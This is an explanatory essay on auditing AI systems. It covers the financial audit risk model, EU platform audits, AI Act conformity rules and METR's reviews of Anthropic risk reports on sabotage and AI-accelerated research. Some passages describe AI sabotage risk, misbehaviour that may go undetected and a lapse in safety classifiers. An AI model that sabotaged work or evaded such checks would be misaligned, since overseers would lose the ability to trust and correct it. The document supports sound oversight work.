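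The real gap may be larger, because the researchers used a program, *FairFace*, to estimate gender, race and age from each photo, and random labelling mistakes tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose the true accuracies for two groups are 70% and 60%, and a tenth of the faces in each labelled group belong to the other one. The measured accuracies would be 69% and 61%, so a ten-point gap would look like an eight-point gap. Such labels also describe how a person looks to others, not how they identify, as *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025) points out about its own categories.

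The fairness work may also have increased the data protection risk. The researchers labeled every face in the dataset with an estimate of racial origin, which is among the kinds of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. They had rated the data protection dimension medium and left it out, and they didn't examine whether the labels added to the risk.

A stricter assessor could reasonably have judged the improved system much better than the baseline but not yet ready to pass. The improvement is still valuable. Nobody knew how the software performed for different groups before the second study, which produced figures that anyone can now debate.

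### What the tests found that the documents had not

In the first study, the researchers relied on published accuracy results and judged that the system performed well enough. In the second, they ran a model and found that its probabilities were almost useless. They conclude that a review of documents alone can miss serious problems and that assessors also need technical tests.

The conclusion is right, but the two studies are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The rebuilt model showed the low confidence, and the original may have behaved differently. The catalog also has a separate risk area for uncertainty estimates, with its own criteria and test reports. Complete documentation therefore had to include the missing measurement, and a strict assessor could have noticed its absence without running any tests.

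Even so, an assessor who has only documents can ask for a missing test but can't see the result. Someone who runs the model can also try inputs the developer never considered, such as a picture of a person wearing a real headscarf instead of a photo with a bar across it. Documents are still necessary for other questions, because no test of EmoPy could have shown which emotions the artist wanted the system to recognise or where it should not be used.

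Some developers of assessment methods are trying to connect the two. Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) announced plans to supplement its qualitative evaluation with a quantitative one based on measured data. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes software for regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. The developer fills in a machine-readable profile of the system, which the software uses to select suitable tests and checklists from a shared library. This could save assessors from inventing a test for every question, but someone would still have to decide what result is good enough.

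### The researchers' criticisms of the catalog

Like Brajovic and colleagues, Autischer and colleagues found the catalog thorough but cumbersome. They add that some of its questions are nearly identical. They don't report how many hours they spent, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is for a company. Poretschkin and colleagues let developers refer back to an earlier answer when one measure addresses several risks, which reduces the writing, though there is still as much to read.

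The researchers also object that the catalog deals only with documentation and never directly with code. A project that consists only of code is almost impossible to assess with it, and even the structure of the neural network comes up only indirectly. They see this as an advantage for companies that want to keep their code secret, but an external auditor might see it as a drawback for the same reason.

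The researchers' most useful criticism is that the catalog gives little guidance on how to answer its questions. For instance, it required them to set and justify a target but contained no worked example for a system like theirs, and they ended up with a round number, 60%, that they didn't explain. A public collection of past assessments, with the targets and the reasons for them, would help without imposing one threshold on everybody.

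The first study compares the catalog with two alternatives:

- *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, from TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, is more technical and could supply some of the missing guidance. But the full list of requirements is not public, and it initially covers only low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.
- *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, from the public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, groups its questions by topic and comes with a spreadsheet. The researchers expect it to be faster, but only for auditors who already know a lot about AI.

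The researchers also praise the catalog's opening profile, which gave them a good overview of the system, and its distinction between the model and the software around it, which helped them decide what to assess. In the second study, they found the catalog most useful as a guide during development, because each question they couldn't answer became a task and they built up the documentation as they worked. They stress that passing does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act, since the catalog is neither a harmonised standard nor a conformity assessment procedure.

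### Other pilots

Two studies of one artwork by the same team are a narrow basis for judging a procedure meant for every kind of AI system. The researchers in Graz didn't examine all the relevant dimensions, but Fraunhofer IAIS does in the "AI Trustworthiness Check" it offers. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) also reports that many companies use the catalog, and calls it a kind of gold standard in Germany. But the number of users doesn't show whether the catalog finds the important faults, and the institute has an interest in the catalog's success.

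The Graz group has since turned to a use with higher stakes. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the catalog for software that interviews job seekers through a chatbot, extracts their skills and recommends vacancies. One test would replace gendered words in an interview transcript and check whether the software still finds the same skills. If it lists "cleaning" less often when the speaker no longer sounds like a woman, it has learned a stereotype. Nobody has yet used this design to assess a working system.

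Other pilots have different purposes. Fraunhofer IPA's *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026) presents results from a project to help 15 companies in Baden-Württemberg comply with the EU AI Act and the EU's new machinery rules. Autischer and colleagues also cite a 2025 pilot of AI certification in the financial industry.

As their next step, Autischer and colleagues suggest assessing a model that a company actually uses. An easier experiment is already possible because they have published their code, test results and finished model. A second team could run both versions on the same pictures, set its own targets before seeing the results, and check whether it reaches the same verdict.

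## What does an external auditor need before accepting that measures suffice?

An external auditor usually has a few weeks to judge whether a developer's safeguarding argument holds. That isn't enough time to check everything, so the auditor has to decide how much checking is enough. Financial auditors use a formula to plan how much to check.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

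Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that contain a significant error. For that to happen, the error must arise (inherent risk), the company's checks must fail to stop it (control risk), and the auditor's tests must miss it (detection risk). The auditor can only estimate the first two, because they depend on the company, but can reduce the third by testing more.

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. If inherent risk is 100% and control risk is 50%, detection risk can be at most 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk stays the same, detection risk can be at most 20%.

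For the automated lender, the "error" could be that it wrongly rejects at least 1% of the people who clearly meet the bank's own rules. The auditor tests randomly chosen decisions and approves the lender only if none of them is wrong. The number of tests then follows from the detection risk:

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Permitted detection risk | Decisions to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 |
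| 100% | 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 161 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

A larger sample is one possible response to a higher risk. Ciferi's *Where risk of material misstatement breaks down*, a guide for auditors, gives two others, more persuasive evidence and testing closer to the end of the financial year. For the lender, the second would mean testing the version that applicants face now instead of last spring's.

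The last row shows how dangerous the formula can be. Two optimistic guesses, 10% and 50%, are enough to remove all testing.

A 5% audit risk also doesn't mean that 5% of favourable reports are wrong. In 100 audits like the one in the second row, 50 systems have the error, and the auditor misses it in five. Those five systems and the 50 without the error all get favourable reports, so five of the 55 reports, or 9%, are wrong. In the first row the error is certain, so every favourable report is wrong. The formula helps an auditor plan tests, but a reader can't use it to decide how much to trust the result.

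For AI systems, the percentages are little more than guesses, because nobody knows how often a new lending model turns out to be unfair. Financial auditors have decades of experience with errors in inventories and unpaid invoices, but even they struggle to separate inherent risk from control risk. The qualitative reasoning still applies to AI, though. The more likely a fault is, and the weaker the developer's own checks, the more the auditor has to test.

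### The same three risks in EU platform law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies this reasoning to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and mitigate risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The rules for the auditors are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which defines all four terms:

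- **Inherent risk** is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service itself, its context and the nature of the legal duty.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the provider's internal controls don't prevent a misstatement, or don't find and correct it in time.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters for the verdict.
- **Audit risk** is the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion about compliance.

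Auditors have to consider the first three risks for each duty before they start testing, but the regulation doesn't require them to quantify or multiply the risks. Google (2024), for instance, published an audit report on YouTube whose appendix assesses the three risks for each duty.

Inherent risk here means the risk of breaking the law, whereas the Fraunhofer catalog rates possible damage. A social network that could do enormous harm may still have a low inherent risk of breaching a simple duty, such as the duty to publish a contact address.

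"Misstatement" covers omissions and errors in what the provider reports, and also errors in the test environment it sets up for the auditor. For example, a platform would be making a misstatement if it let its auditor test a copy of its recommendation software that behaved better than the real one.

Before an audit starts, the provider must give the auditors a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and all its past measurements. It must then give them access to its data, computer systems, test environments and premises, and let them question its staff. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

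The auditor judges whether mitigations are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the provider dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. The auditor must always test the provider's internal controls, but must test the algorithms themselves only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.

The biggest weakness is that auditors have to base their criteria on the provider's own benchmarks. If a provider meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

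### What the platform auditors concluded

John Albert of the University of Amsterdam reviewed the first round of audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself. Its analysis gives percentages, from which the numbers of services can be calculated.

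| Conclusion on risk mitigation | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with or without comments | 14 | 17 |
| Negative | 1 | 2 |
| No conclusion | 4 | 4 |
| **Services audited** | **19** | **23** |

The first column combines the duties to assess and mitigate risks, and the second covers mitigation alone. Ten of the 17 positive conclusions in the second round came with comments.

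The platforms did much worse overall. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion, since one failed duty is enough to produce one. The duty they failed most often was to tell users promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. According to KPMG, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, compared with 9% for mitigation.

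Platforms probably did better in the audits on protecting society than on sending notifications because an auditor can easily check whether a notification arrived on time, but has no agreed measure of whether a platform has done enough against, say, disinformation. Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a mitigation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised the first reports for saying too little about the data, metrics and methods behind judgements of effectiveness. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also reports limited testing and a reluctance to test recommendation software. The 17 positive conclusions are therefore weak evidence that the mitigations work.

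X, formerly Twitter, received the only negative conclusion in the first round. Its policy was to leave more borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, objected that X had counted this policy only as a mitigation, although leaving the posts online can also increase the risk. X also claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment.

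X did not follow FTI's recommendations and hired another auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on many duties that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. This advice also explains the four missing conclusions in the first round. The caution is understandable, but it leaves the public without an auditor's view of the platforms that have raised the most concern.

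In other respects, auditors followed the logic of the audit risk model. The fashion retailer Zalando's auditors never considered its internal controls good enough to rely on, so they always did at least some testing of the outcomes themselves. KPMG found no platform whose controls over its recommendation software were mature enough for an auditor to test only the controls.

Platforms are now publishing their third round of risk reports under the Digital Services Act. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a case in which an auditor rejected a platform's argument for leaving out a mitigation. Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

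ChatGPT will soon face such audits too. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed it as a very large search engine, with extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The audits will cover its search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

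Auditors distinguish two standard degrees of confidence. For **limited assurance**, they mainly interview staff and look for oddities in the figures, then report that nothing has come to their attention that suggests the claim is wrong. For **reasonable assurance**, they gather enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all important respects. Platform audits require reasonable assurance, which the delegated regulation defines as high but not absolute.

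Suppose the bank claims that its approval gap between men and women is at most three percentage points in every income band. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask how staff calculate the gap and compare this month's figures with last month's. These checks could miss a mistake such as leaving out all applications from the bank's branches, because the figures might still be steady from month to month. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would trace a sample of applications from the bank's records into the calculation, and would probably notice that those from branches were missing.

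Neither term describes how safe the system is. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a bank meets its own target even if the target is a gap of 20 points. A buyer therefore has to check both the degree of assurance and the claim it applies to.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two degrees are too few for frontier AI, where auditors' access varies enormously. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

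| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information comes from the company, and the auditor has to take more of it on trust. | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best current practice, proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
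| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's honesty as well | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap shows why the difference between the first two levels matters. An AAL-1 auditor who tested the public product would have found the biological classifiers working. An AAL-2 auditor might have asked for a list of every way people access the models and tested the classifiers on each, including the feedback platforms where the classifiers were missing.

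For such an audit, a company might have to let auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training process, its governance records and its use of computing power. Companies have good reason to hesitate because a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. One solution is to show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

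Companies may also fear what an auditor would write down. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) points out that when a firm documents a weakness, regulators, claimants and competitors can use the record against it, and that the firm can avoid this by keeping quiet. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for independent certification, but any audit that depends on the company's cooperation faces this problem.

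Unlike the platform rules, the AAL proposal would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria. It would also standardise the terms for hiring auditors, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. X changed its auditor, which shows why both provisions matter.

### How to attack an assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The safeguarding argument of Poretschkin and colleagues is similar. A small case for the lender might look like this:

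- **Claim:** Women and men in a comparable financial position have the same chance of a loan.
- **Argument:** People in the same income and debt band are in a comparable position, the approval gap is at most three points in every band, and the bank uses the version it tested.
- **Evidence:** The definition of the bands, the test report, and the log of software releases.

The auditor can first challenge the evidence. By recalculating the gap from the original records, the auditor might find that the developer had removed incomplete applications, which came more often from women, and that including them widens the gap from two points to five.

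The argument may be weak even if the evidence is sound. Suppose a lender treats applicants as comparable when their current incomes fall in the same band. A woman on parental leave then falls into a lower band than a man with the same job and salary, although she will soon earn as much as he does. The lender could treat everyone in each band alike and still treat her unfairly. A larger sample would not reveal this, because the fault is in how the lender defines "comparable".

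The auditor can also look for a counterexample to the claim itself, for instance by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the lender approves the man and rejects the woman, the developer has to explain why. One such pair doesn't prove a general pattern, but it is a good reason to test more pairs.

A long argument can also be weaker than any of its parts. If a conclusion depends on four independent statements and the auditor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all four are true is about 81% (0.95⁴). Developers often respond to criticism by adding documents, but these help only if they support the weakest statement.

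Assurance cases have failed badly in the past. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger and had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. People who write a case to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An auditor should therefore ask the developer which objections it considered, and what the tests would have shown if the claim had been false. Tests that would have given the same results either way are not evidence for the claim.

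### Reading the developer's tests or running new ones

An auditor who only reads a developer's report can't tell whether the developer reported only its best attempt at a test. A lender with a 1% rate of harmful errors has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-decision test once, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. If the auditor also runs one fresh test of that size, the lender's chance of passing both falls to about 3% (63% × 5%).

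A fresh test also lets the auditor choose the inputs. The developer may have tested only complete applications in perfect German, while the auditor can include applications with missing pages, spelling mistakes or foreign payslips.

But the developer knows the system better, and has had months instead of weeks to test it. It may have tested 30,000 decisions when the auditor can test only 300. The auditor could pick 300 of the 30,000 at random and have independent experts judge them again. If the developer had recorded at least 1% of the results wrongly, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. This check lets the auditor use the larger test without simply trusting it, though it can't reveal cases that the developer left out.

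It makes sense to read the developer's documents first and then test where its evidence is weakest. Platform audits work roughly this way, since auditors must test the algorithms when they have doubts. But much of the information that could raise doubts comes from the provider itself. So for any dimension with a high risk rating, an auditor should run at least a few tests that the developer didn't choose and doesn't know about in advance, even if the documents look convincing.

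### Who must be convinced under the EU AI Act?

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the type of high-risk system determines whether anyone outside the company must agree that the measures suffice before the system goes on sale. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations that national authorities have approved for this purpose, carry out these outside assessments.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
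|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | The provider |
| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as emotion recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| The same biometric uses in other cases | A notified body |
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body |

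In the first case, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match the documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The bank's automated lender falls under internal control, so its provider doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company before launch. Authorities can ask for the documents later, and a bank that buys such a system can require an outside audit in the contract.

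A notified body has more power than an auditor the developer has hired voluntarily. It can get full access to the training and test data where its assessment requires this. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

The emotion-reading art installation from Graz falls under the strictest of these rules. Once the Annex III rules apply, a company wanting to sell it as a high-risk system would need a notified body unless it could apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full.

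General-purpose models have no conformity assessment of this kind. Instead, the voluntary Code of Practice expects developers of the most capable models to have qualified outside evaluators test them, in addition to their own staff. Developers can skip the outside evaluation in some cases, for example if they searched in time and found nobody suitable.

### What the missing standards mean for both sides

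Most of the harmonised standards are still missing, so a provider has to work out for itself what, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and an authority may later disagree. Providers of biometric systems also cannot choose internal control unless the Commission adopts common specifications in place of the missing standards.

A notified body can't point to a clause that the provider has failed to meet when it rejects a system, and it may have to defend its own judgement if it accepts a system and someone is later harmed. Two bodies could also reach different verdicts on the same system, which gives providers a reason to look for the more lenient one. Notified bodies may respond by checking procedures instead, as most platform auditors did.

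Finished standards will help, but an assessor will still have to judge whether the provider's risk limits are reasonable, because the draft standard on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. The standards may also reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems, because a provider that applies them in full will no longer need a notified body.

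## Why do external auditors remain unconvinced?

An external auditor can agree that a risk is low and still reject the developer's argument for it. The best public record of such disagreements is METR's reviews of several reports in which Anthropic estimates the risks from its own models. METR, the nonprofit that tested Claude Mythos 5, accepted Anthropic's overall rating in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026, but it had objections each time.

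### Two reviews about sabotage

METR's first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning here that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and argued that the rating would also hold for some future models. METR (2025) received Anthropic's redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained extra evidence. Both sides revised their documents, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

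Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the original report and a revised version from March, and agreed with the rating, but found some of the reasoning weak and thought some kinds of misbehaviour might have gone undetected. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR called the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in places.

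### A correct conclusion with weak support

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered automated research. An AI that could do research without people might speed up work on dangerous technology, including more capable AI, before anyone had developed safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low for Opus 4.6 and all its weaker models, based partly on a survey of its staff about how they used Opus 4.6.

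In its May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to this kind of survey.

A hypothetical survey shows why these faults matter. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do their job, and all 20 answer no. If they are a random sample, up to 14% of all the company's researchers might still answer yes, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 in fact left the question blank and would have answered yes, that upper limit rises to about 22%. That person may also have the job that is easiest to automate, in which case their answer matters more than the other 19.

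A yes-or-no question would also miss researchers who still do their own jobs but now finish three times as much work. METR made the same objection to Anthropic's overall argument, since AI could greatly accelerate AI research long before it could do all of it. An assessment of full automation alone could therefore rate the risk very low until shortly before it became serious.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. The tests are the better evidence, since a company might not announce that its model had automated research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

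Auditors can reasonably object to a risk report even when its conclusion is correct, because the report also serves as a template for the next one, and the next model will be more capable. If a small survey with coarse answers is enough to show that a weak model is safe, it may appear to show the same for a dangerous one. The unexplained 60% target in the emotion-recognition study from Graz had a similar weakness.

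METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing, as well as other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. It also updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR advises readers to use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice because readers who saw only a corrected report would not learn what the company had been willing to publish without outside criticism.

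### The estimate just below two

By August 2026, AI was clearly accelerating Anthropic's research. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its second Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and kept the rating for automated research at low. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, because the models now did too well on its best tests for the results to show the models' limits.

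METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

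The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.3 or 1.97. The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy was two. If the estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of 0.2 and an equal chance of being too high or too low, there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was above two. An auditor would expect the company to publish the estimate with its margin of error.

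### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then investigated the speed-up itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing power and staff numbers, but did not ask to try the models. Although Anthropic could decline individual requests, METR got more access than it had expected.

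Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified, gradable tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

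In September, METR had also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic's progress had therefore roughly doubled while people were still doing part of the research, a possibility that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

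METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August report and was published on 5 November with the results of the investigation. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But the second matters a great deal for an audit, because a low rating today is less reassuring about the months ahead if a developer can miss its own warning.

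As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for crossing the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to something like more computing power. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. In her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

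The definition looks precise, but small differences in interpretation can change the answer. On METR's central figures, progress is at 2 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would therefore be at 1.2 times the old rate. One can then calculate two factors:

| Comparison | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Today's progress with the old rate | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 |
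| Today's progress with what it would be without AI | 2 ÷ 1.2 | about 1.7 |

Cotra's reading of the policy uses the first comparison. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast, and that statement seems to use the second. Cotra and Anthropic could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the factor had reached two.

The old rate is also open to dispute. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 10 points a year on an index before AI helped much, but 12 points a year during the best sustained stretch. If they now gain 19 points a year, progress is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best stretch. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, and Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so the choice between the average and the best stretch could matter.

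In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic and METR now both treat the threshold as met, but they disagree about whether it was crossed earlier. If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic says it declared the threshold met before its current models had crossed it, which would be suitably cautious. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. A developer could avoid such disputes by fixing the baseline, the index and the calculation in advance, and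 by having an outsider run the calculation each month.

### The same data, several explanations

Even a perfectly defined threshold would not have settled the matter, because several estimates fit the data. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

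When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation gives an auditor more reason than the second to think the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

The Anthropic staff doing the research also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

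In informal polls on Slack, where people voted with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It seems to contradict an overall factor of two, but Cotra shows how both could be true. Her argument has three steps, here with simple numbers:

- Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
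- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work increases, researchers have to get nine times as much done to triple the rate, because the rate grows with the square root of the work.
- At the faster pace, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, so they need still more work to keep it going.

Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up is perhaps tenfold. She calls this very uncertain, but it is surprisingly close to the 12 in the polls. The result depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work counted for 70% instead of half, they would need to do only about five times as much work to triple the rate. Twelve times as much work would then more than double overall progress, unless the staff had overestimated their own speed. We therefore can't tell from the polls whether the true factor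 is nearer 1.5 or 3, and an auditor who already expects one of these numbers can easily find support for it.

An experiment that distinguishes between the explanations would help more than further measurements of the same kind. For example, a company could choose comparable research projects at random, let staff use the best model on half of them, and record how long each project took. This would be expensive, and staff would resent losing their best tool, but it would be better evidence than benchmark scores or emoji.

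### Faults that nobody has found

Some claims in a risk report are about things nobody has observed. When Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage very low, it relied partly on not having found dangerous behaviour, and METR objected that some might have gone undetected. A developer can't answer this objection by listing what it did find. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap shows the objection is realistic.

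Auditors can sometimes estimate how many faults are still undiscovered. Suppose a developer's testers find 20 kinds of fault in a model's behaviour. An outside team that hasn't seen their results finds ten, of which eight are also on the developer's list. The developer's testers found 80% of the faults the outside team found. If they also found 80% of all the faults, there are 25 in total. The two teams together found 22, so about three remain.

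This estimate works only if the faults that one team misses are no harder than the rest for the other team to find. If both teams use similar tests, they will probably miss the same subtle faults, and the true number will be higher than three. An auditor whose methods are very different from the developer's learns more than one who repeats the developer's tests. An auditor who only reads the developer's report can't make such an estimate. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misaligned models was limited to reading the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight.

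### What the public can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

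Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount hard to state exactly.

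The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what makes one laboratory twice as fast would help its competitors and could speed up the very process that worries METR. But a company would also have a commercial reason to hide evidence that made it look reckless, and an outsider can't tell which kind of evidence was redacted. METR found that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

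A reader with only the public benchmark data could defend almost any factor between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's conclusion that the factor is around two, and that AI is the main cause, rests largely on evidence that the reader can't see. METR's deep access justifies a higher assurance level for METR's own judgement, but it gives little assurance to someone who doubts METR.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a condition of getting the assessment at all. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Lawmakers could then check the conclusions without competitors seeing the details, provided nobody leaked them.

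A quicker solution would be to let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have started something similar. It was allowed to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, as thezvi pointed out at the time.

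### Who controls what METR publishes

Until autumn 2026, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing a review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under these terms for their October review. Anthropic could also redact any part of that review, but it neither blocked nor redacted it. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

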